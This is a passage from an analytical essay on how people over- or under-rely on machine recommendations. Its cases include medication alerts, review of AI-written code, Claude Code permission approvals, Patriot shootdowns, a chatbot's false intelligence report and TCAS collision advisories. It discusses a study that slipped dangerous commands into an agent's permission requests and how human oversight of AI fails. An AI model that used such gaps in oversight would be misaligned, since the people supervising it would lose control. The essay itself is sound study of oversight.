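About three weeks later, the controllers came back and solved the conflicts again, this time with suggestions they believed came from an automated system. In fact, half of the suggestions were recordings of the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half were a colleague's different but workable solution. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

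| | Suggestions accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| Heavy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

Controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions when they thought a machine had suggested them. The study reports 64 rejections out of 256, but the procedure it describes would have produced only half as many suggestions, so the percentage is more reliable than the counts. If any solution that keeps the aircraft apart counts as correct, under-reliance was 25% for the controllers' own solutions and 43% for their colleagues'.

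That definition is a bit harsh on the controllers. The researchers had told them that the suggestions would always solve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and had encouraged them to look for ones they preferred, so a controller could reject a safe suggestion in favor of a better one. The study measured acceptance, agreement, response time and difficulty, but did not compare the rejected suggestions with what the controllers did instead, so we don't know whether the rejections made the traffic flow better or worse.

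The rejections also don't necessarily show a bias against machines, because a controller who meets the same conflict twice may solve it differently the second time. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested this in 2015 with 14 Swedish controllers, who each solved one conflict four times by hand. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right, but most were consistent in a broader sense, such as always steering one aircraft to pass behind the other, even if they didn't always move the same one. The researchers concluded that this ordinary variation could explain why the Irish controllers had rejected a quarter of their own solutions.

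The researchers tried to measure bias directly by showing five experienced controllers suggestions attributed either to another controller or to automation. These controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, which left almost no room for the label to affect acceptance. The other nine controllers, all trainees, accepted 26 of 36. In a questionnaire, participants rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer, although the solutions were the same. Two people said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with, which is another reason to distinguish reliance from trust.

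The experienced Swedish controllers accepted 95% of the advice, while their Irish colleagues had accepted 66% in a similar simulator. Five people are too few to show why the rates differed, and treating either figure as the normal rate for experts would be rash.

Traffic affected acceptance about as much as the source of the solution did. Hilburn, Westin and Borst suggest that controllers under pressure did not fully evaluate the advice before accepting it. Because every suggestion worked, less thorough checking looked like better judgement. If some suggestions had been wrong, the same haste could have led to over-reliance, which the experiment could not detect. The researchers found no difference between suggestions in approval mode and those in veto mode, probably because the controllers nearly always answered before the 15 seconds ran out.

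Based on these findings, Westin and colleagues suggest that a system should start by solving conflicts the way its user does, then move gradually towards better solutions as the user comes to accept it. Otherwise, a controller who needs experience of a new system to trust it may not trust it enough to gain that experience. Westin recognises an ethical problem with this approach, because a familiar style can win trust regardless of how well the system performs. Controllers would probably not be suspicious enough of a system that copied their style but made more mistakes.

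### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Hilburn, Westin and Borst knew that all their advice would work, but a company or hospital that looks through its records usually knows only how much advice people accepted. Suppose a share *p* of a machine's recommendations are right. Then

$$\text{Acceptance rate} = p\,(1 - \text{under-reliance}) + (1 - p) \times \text{over-reliance}$$

Even if *p* is known, this equation has two unknowns. Person B, in the earlier example, accepted 80% of the recommendations from a machine that was right 80% of the time, but someone who accepted all the right ones and none of the wrong ones would have the same acceptance rate.

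The acceptance rate is least useful for judging how people treat the rarer kind of recommendation, whether right or wrong. If nearly all recommendations are right, for example, the rate hardly changes whether people accept or reject the few wrong ones. The same problem applies to right recommendations when nearly all are wrong. The rare cases are often the ones that matter most, such as a single dangerous command among hundreds of safe ones.

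### Medication alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug by computer, the system may warn that the dose is too high or the patient is allergic. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. These systems mostly apply fixed rules. Doctors reject their advice more often than people reject advice from almost any other machine. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that doctors in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts and gave no reason for more than a third of the overrides.

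Many of those overrides may have been right. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Pharmacists and doctors who checked the patients' records judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Doctors' most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

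Two of the reviewed studies show that an override rate can be misleading. Both included alerts about patients whose kidneys might not clear a drug properly.

| | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinics | 78.0% | 12.0% | 69 |
| Intensive care | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12 |

The last column follows from the other two. Intensive care had the higher override rate, but the clinics had nearly six times as many inappropriate overrides per alert, so override rates alone would be a poor guide to where to send inspectors. Inappropriate overrides also seem to harm patients, since all five studies that looked for harmful drug effects found more of them after such overrides.

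Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, give enough detail to calculate both reliance rates. They examined 382 alerts that appeared in a Seoul hospital's emergency department between August 2019 and June 2020. The alerts were lines of text on the screen that doctors could ignore without clicking anything. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read each patient's records and decided whether the alert was relevant and whether the doctor responded appropriately.

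| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Reviewers could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alerts (354) | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Doctors overrode 93% of the alerts, and 340 of the 355 overrides were justified. But they also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, so under-reliance was 54%, while over-reliance was about 2%. The doctors responded correctly 353 times, one fewer than if they had overridden every alert without reading it. They did save 13 patients from a questionable prescription, but they also followed at least eight alerts they should have ignored. Whether this was better than overriding every alert depends on what would have happened to those patients.

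Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and more than nine in ten of these alerts were irrelevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so doctors also miss the ones that could prevent harm. The 15 missed alerts fit this explanation, but some of the doctors may have read the alert and made a mistake. The records don't show which happened.

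Park and colleagues also found that the hospital's computer log overstated how often doctors accepted alerts. According to the log, doctors had accepted 182 of the 382 alerts in the sample, nearly half, by withdrawing the prescription. But in at least 155 of those cases they ordered the same drug for the same patient within 48 hours.

The exact percentages probably don't apply to other alerts, because Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors override especially often and left out warnings about combinations of drugs. The reviewers also found it difficult to judge whether a doctor had responded appropriately. Their agreement scored 0.28 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so another panel might have judged some cases differently.

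Doctors accept some kinds of alert more readily. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes a warning about patients whose genes make them slow to break down common painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37%. The rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. The overall rate stayed between 34% and 40% every year, with no sign that doctors became more or less willing to follow the alert as they got used to it.

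Most of the overrides had an obvious possible reason, which was that the patient had taken this type of painkiller before. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for these patients but only about 4% (calculated from the published counts) for the others. A doctor who knows that a patient took the drug safely last year has evidence that wasn't factored into the alert, although past tolerance doesn't guarantee that a new prescription is safe.

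### Reviewing code that AI has written

Software companies show the opposite pattern. People there accept recommendations at a high rate and receive far more than they can examine. A programmer normally proposes a change to a program by submitting a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before the change goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of changes they completed.

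They did so in ten months. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as written by AI. The number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to read.

| Share of all changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
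| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and approved most of the extra changes without reading them closely, though a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong also leaves no comment.

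Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, and allowed for their size, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. Code got less review because there was too much of it. The pressure came from a growing queue, as it does for pathologists, rather than from a countdown.

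The company's revert rate fell slightly even as human review declined. This rate is the share of changes that undo an earlier one, often because it caused a problem. It would probably have risen sharply if the new code had been constantly breaking things, so the result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The revert rate can't show that review was still catching errors. Someone has to notice a faulty change before anyone can revert it, and fewer people were reading the code. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and developers find and revert half of them. If the faulty share doubles to 4% but developers find and revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 1%. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The number of bug fixes per developer rose faster than the number of changes, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes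 dealt with old faults or new ones.

Dividing reverts by a growing number of changes also hides some of the increase in reverts. The researchers estimate that each developer made about 1.8 times as many changes and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the rate fell while the number of reverts rose. He and colleagues point out that counting reverts misses incidents, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Measuring over-reliance would require examining a sample of approved changes to find out how many were faulty when approved.

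Human review is also sometimes thin in open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the completed changes that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller gap between AI-assisted and other changes, with people reviewing about 80% of the changes without traceable AI use and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those with it. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so it came mainly from people who submitted many changes.

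The same study found that reviewers' comments per line of code had halved since early 2024, both for code with traceable AI use and for code without it. This drop may exaggerate the decline in attention, because a reviewer who makes two comments on each change will make fewer per line as changes get longer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

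### Approving an agent's commands

A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes and runs software by itself. In approval mode, it asks the user for permission before running certain commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of these requests.

By itself, a high approval rate could reflect excellent judgement. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects it along with 29 harmless ones has an approval rate of 97%, as does a user who approves the dangerous command and rejects 30 harmless ones.

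To measure over-reliance, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would actually run. Only 143 testers stopped it, so over-reliance was 86%. Nobody could have calculated this figure from the approval rate.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. They may have stopped reading because every earlier request had been harmless, which would be the opposite of the doctors' habit of overriding. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

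The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Each saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless ones they refused, so we can't calculate under-reliance. The company also published the results to support replacing most approval requests in its product with an automated check, which it reports stopped 89% of the same commands.

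Claude Code's users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them when the agent describes what it intends to do and asks for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a technical command, and users see it before the work begins, when changing course takes little effort. Users may reject a workable plan because they want something different, as the controllers could, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they caught.

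The approval rate also covers only the requests that users saw. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Those users had accepted many later commands in advance, and none of these count towards the 97%.

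## Accident and incident investigations

Accident investigators usually start from a recommendation they know was wrong, unlike researchers who study records of everyday use. They can then work backwards through what the machine displayed, what the operators knew and what they had been trained to do.

### Two friendly aircraft

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. It can run in approval mode, which the Army calls semi-automatic, or in veto mode, which the Army calls automatic. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

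On 23 March, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's study of the human side of the accidents, writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, quotes a British inquiry that put the time at about one minute. The two figures may have different starting points.

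Even a minute would have been of limited use, because the crew had little to check the classification against. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence units also shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". And a real anti-radiation missile could have hit the crew's radar if they had dismissed it.

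After the Tornado accident, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently so that somebody would take a second look before anything fired. This precaution failed about a week later, in an incident that Hawley (2017) reconstructs in *Patriot Wars*. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its seeker to look for the ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

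Once the launchers were on standby, an order to ready them also counted as approval to attack. The tactical director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure, so he gave that approval without meaning to. This is awkward to count as over-reliance, because he may not yet have decided whether to act on the machine's classification.

The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation was a poor match for this war. It suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. A system that mistook only one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile would add about two false targets to the nine real ones. US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. The calculation is rough because several batteries could track the same flight, but when a hazard is rare,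 even a tiny error rate can make many of the alerts false.

The crews had learned not to expect the software to misclassify what it was tracking. Hawley's 2007 report describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training relied on rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes made such errors, but developers had not fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The crews trusted the system too much, partly because nobody had given them the information they needed to judge its reliability.

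### Better crews or better software?

Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If the system acts unless the crew vetoes it, a crew that never intervenes has the same effect as no crew, with over-reliance at 100% and under-reliance at zero. US policy required "positive human control" of automated weapons, but Hawley writes that in practice this could mean little more than having somebody at the controls.

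He is not confident that training can solve the problem. He writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of job, because people are so poor at staying alert while nothing happens. The general who asked for the study described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Ding traces the accidents further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. It has usually followed the *waterfall* model, in which developers fix the requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. Soldiers try it near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design. In Ding's account, the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, left operators to cope with the system's known weaknesses in identifying aircraft. Ding argues that more experienced crews would probably not have made the accidents much less likely, because they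 would still have had too little time and information to overrule the machine.

Ding relies heavily on Hawley's evidence, and Hawley himself blames decisions that developers, trainers and commanders made years earlier, but they disagree about how much a better crew could have done. Ding's argument is stronger for the Tornado, since even a crew that doubted the classification would have had few ways to test it. The F/A-18 case is harder to decide, because the launch could have been prevented either by a tactical director who remembered which mode the batteries were in or by software that asked for confirmation before firing.

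In 2006 the Army tested new software, which fixed many of the faults from 2003, together with a new battalion command centre. Hawley's team found that the test unit's training had again fallen short. Mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Better software was therefore not enough for a poorly trained unit, but the test can't show whether a well-trained unit would have managed with the old software.

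Ding also contrasts three accidents involving waterfall software with a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with software that its own developers had built with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the developers fixed it within 12 hours. This is a plausible example of what close contact with users can achieve, but it covers only one 17-day operation. The Pentagon has typically used the waterfall model, so many of its successes must have come from that model too. A fair comparison would need accident rates for both methods.

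The acquisition account does explain one Patriot failure that vigilance could hardly have prevented. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Because of a timing error, the software tracked missiles less precisely the longer the computer ran. The people relying on the system didn't understand this. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

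### What changed after the shootdowns

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, stopped them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the new rule would have done. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

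The Army also increased oversight of decisions to fire. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. According to Hawley, however, it did not make training substantially longer, and similar incidents still occurred in later tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

A more recent accident also involved misplaced confidence in equipment. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during an attack by Houthi forces in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025), a data link that shares information between ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening.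 Navy investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" that the link and the identification equipment were working properly.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Published estimates of the death toll range from just over 150 to about 180, and most of the dead were children. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of Maven, a command system made by the software company Palantir that can recommend targets.

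The explanations for the strike come mainly from press reports. According to CNN's account of preliminary findings, relayed by Air Force Times, US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that the site was a school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) notes that reports citing US officials also attribute the strike to ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

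Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

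Outdated data and over-reliance are separate explanations, though both may be true. If the database still listed a military site, a planner working without AI could have chosen the same target. Palantir's software could also have worked as designed and passed on a wrong entry. To establish over-reliance, investigators would need to show that the software recommended the school and that somebody accepted the recommendation. To establish automation bias, they would also need to show that somebody saw contrary evidence, such as a warning, and set it aside, since an unopened note would show only that nobody checked.

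Lawmakers asked whether a human had verified the target and, according to Air Force Times, were still waiting for an official explanation. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, an aggregator's summary, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper insisted humans approved the strike. Their approval doesn't show that anyone verified the target, because people can approve what they haven't checked, as most of Anthropic's testers did with a dangerous command.

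A lack of trained people may have been a bigger problem than a lack of time. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but checking each one for ten minutes would take about 167 hours of work, which 21 people could do in a single eight-hour shift. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's early work on Maven, called targeting a moribund career field and said that he could barely find people to fill such jobs in 2017. He saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

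The known change since the strike is a software upgrade. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir changed the system to review its underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. This could help if the software also draws on newer information, such as recent satellite images, but if it only rereads the same outdated entry, it will again identify the site as military.

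### A false report about a ship's cargo

Lillis and Cohen (2026) described a different kind of incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN that September. According to an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation.

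*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's reporting that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence before reaching a conclusion, which the analyst then had AI rewrite in the usual format for military intelligence.

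What the analyst asked the chatbot, how the chatbot presented its answer and whether the analyst checked it are not public. Officials found the error when they took a closer look, but no other details of how they found it are public. CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Feng (2026) notes that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The whole account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

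The analyst accepted a wrong answer, which is over-reliance, but nobody has shown that the analyst had evidence against it. Keating therefore goes further than the evidence allows in calling the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. The commanders' part is different because they may not have known that a machine was involved, and people can't calibrate their trust in a machine if they believe a colleague did its work. The commanders received a document in a familiar format and treated it like any other.

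Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to mention how uncertain their information was. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

Schuler mentions no change in procedure since the incident. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

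The closer look did prevent a boarding, so checking worked here too, though late. How reassuring this is depends on what prompted the closer look. A routine review before every operation would probably catch other errors too, but one official's hunch might not recur.

### What accident files leave out

Investigations are good at uncovering failures that nobody thought to test. For instance, none of the experiments on time pressure included an order that launched a missile when the person giving it meant only to prepare for a launch. But investigations can't show how often people misjudge machines, because they begin with cases that went wrong.

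Suppose two crews each receive 100 wrong recommendations, and every one they accept causes an accident. The first crew catches 90 and has ten accidents, while the second catches ten and has 90. Each accident file describes an operator who accepted a wrong recommendation, so a file from one crew looks like a file from the other, and the over-reliance rate calculated from the files is 100% for both crews.

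The public figures on Patriot in 2003 have a similar gap:

| | Patriot fired | Patriot did not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles threatening areas Patriot was defending | 9 | 0 |
| False alarms caused by friendly aircraft or false tracks | 2 | Unknown |

Under-reliance was zero, because Patriot units engaged every missile that threatened the areas they were defending. The rate of over-reliance is unknown, because it depends on how many false alarms there were. It was 100% if the two fatal errors were the only false alarms, but 1% if crews correctly held fire on another 198.

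The Defense Science Board also examined the successes, which was unusual. It judged eight of the nine missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the attacking missiles caused damage or deaths. Crews more suspicious of the system might have spared the two aircraft, but they might also have let a missile through.

Cases where trust in a machine prevented harm rarely lead to an investigation, because nothing went wrong. A case where someone promptly believed a true warning is also much less likely to become famous than one of justified distrust. In the best-known near miss, in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false.

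Accidents can also happen when the machine is right. In 1988, the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Ding, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The display didn't show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to calculate it during combat from readings taken at different times. Investigators who looked only for too much trust in machines would misread this accident.

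Hindsight makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the interceptor after launch, though the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias. The board members knew that the missile on the screen was false, so they could pick out the signs that it was. The tactical director had to find those signs among everything else he was seeing and hearing, while he believed a missile was on its way.

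Once a system has failed, almost any flaw in its design or training looks like a cause, so warnings written before an accident are better evidence than theories formed after it. In 1992, Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of automating air defence, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. US government auditors had also gathered their criticisms of Aegis testing before the *Vincennes* accident. But people tend to remember the warnings that came true. To judge how well such warnings predict accidents, we would also need to know how many were about systems that went on to work safely.

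The choice of investigators affects the findings too. Ding writes that boards of inquiry usually consist of military operators, who don't want to implicate senior procurement officials and so tend not to examine how a system was designed. The 153-page official report on the *Vincennes* refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

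## Deciding in advance who acts when time runs out

Designers can decide in advance who should act when time runs out, instead of leaving investigators to work it out after an accident. They do this by choosing what the machine does when nobody responds in time and what it may never do. People can also review a sample of the machine's actions afterwards. Both methods give people hours or weeks to use their judgement instead of seconds.

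### When nobody answers

In approval mode, a recommendation lapses if the person does nothing, so a shortage of time makes under-reliance more likely. In veto mode, the machine goes ahead unless the person stops it, so over-reliance becomes more likely. Another arrangement lets the machine act without asking within set limits, such as a maximum dose or sum of money, and requires it to stop or ask outside them. Which error is more likely then depends on whoever set the limits, because wide limits allow more wrong actions and narrow ones block more right ones.

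Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, 950 of them right. The operator has time to answer a random 400 and judges 90% of those correctly.

| | Right recommendations not carried out | Wrong recommendations carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval mode | 608 of 950 (64%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Veto mode | 38 of 950 (4%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Automatic action, all cases within limits | 0 of 950 (0%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |

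Approval mode and veto mode differ only in the 600 recommendations that the operator never answers, of which 570 are right and 30 wrong. Veto mode therefore does less harm unless acting on a wrong recommendation is more than 19 times as bad as missing a right one. If the machine is right in a share *p* of cases, this break-even ratio is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The operator's skill doesn't affect the ratio. The default hardly matters if people have time to answer everything, as the Irish air traffic controllers nearly always did.

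The better default depends on the machine's accuracy, so it can change even when the settings don't. Suppose a wrong action is ten times as bad as a missed right one. Veto mode, in which the machine acts unless someone objects, is then better as long as the machine makes more than ten right recommendations for every wrong one. It makes 19 at 95% accuracy but only four at 80%, where approval mode, in which it waits for consent, becomes better.

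Limits on what the machine may do alone can save the operator's time for the cases that need it. If a wrong action would do serious harm in only 300 of the 1,000 cases, the designer can require approval for those and let the machine handle the other 700 alone. The operator, who has time for 400 answers, can then deal with every serious case. Under any arrangement, operators have to know which mode is on. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the officer did not know, and an order to get ready launched a missile.

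### Thirty-five seconds to avoid a collision

Airliners carry a system that works on this timescale, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance and altitude. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first gives a *traffic advisory*, which prompts the crew to look for it. If the two keep converging, a *resolution advisory* instructs the crew to climb, descend or change their vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by radio so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend.

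At high altitude, the resolution advisory comes about 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and lower down it can come as late as 15 seconds before. The software assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute gains 25 feet per second, so 30 seconds of climbing gives about 750 feet. If the crew spent 15 seconds checking the advice instead of five, they would gain only about 500 feet. (Both figures ignore the time it takes to reach that rate of climb.)

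TCAS normally works in approval mode, since the aircraft stays on its course if the pilot does nothing. But regulators now decide in advance how the pilot should respond, largely because of an accident in which one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the air traffic controller.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. They collided, and all 71 people on board died. The official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders:

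| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend; the Tupolev begins its descent |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing crew to descend faster |
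| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. Eight seconds before the collision, the copilot mentioned the climb advice again, but the aircraft kept descending.

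By the definition used so far, this was under-reliance, because the crew rejected a correct recommendation. The rules they flew under explain this better than distrust of machines does. The crew had seconds to choose between TCAS and air traffic control, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, though in this case its instruction was the wrong one. The BFU also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

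The controller didn't know what TCAS had advised, because TCAS didn't send its advisories to the ground and, according to the BFU, he did not notice the Boeing crew's report. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning. It had also disabled his main telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

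Either the controller's plan or the machine's could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it, but each crew followed a different one. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, after each had descended about 1,100 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had stayed level or climbed, the Boeing would have passed at least that far below it.

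### Following the machine

Three months after the accident, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller says. The British text of the current rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control, and forbids them to manoeuvre opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". Guidance from IATA, the airlines' association, sets the same order of priority and also calls for pilots to disengage the autopilot and respond promptly.

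Pilots often fail to do what the rule requires. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) compared advisories with radar recordings from core European airspace. The study covered nine million flight hours, according to their summary in *What's Going On Up There?*, and pilots followed only 38% of the advisories. In 58% of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%.

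These percentages depend on when and how researchers measure the response. Drozdowski and Michalski report that compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, though pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. In Pritchett and Fleming's *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013), pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A measure that requires full compliance can therefore show frequent failures even when pilots comply almost all of the time.

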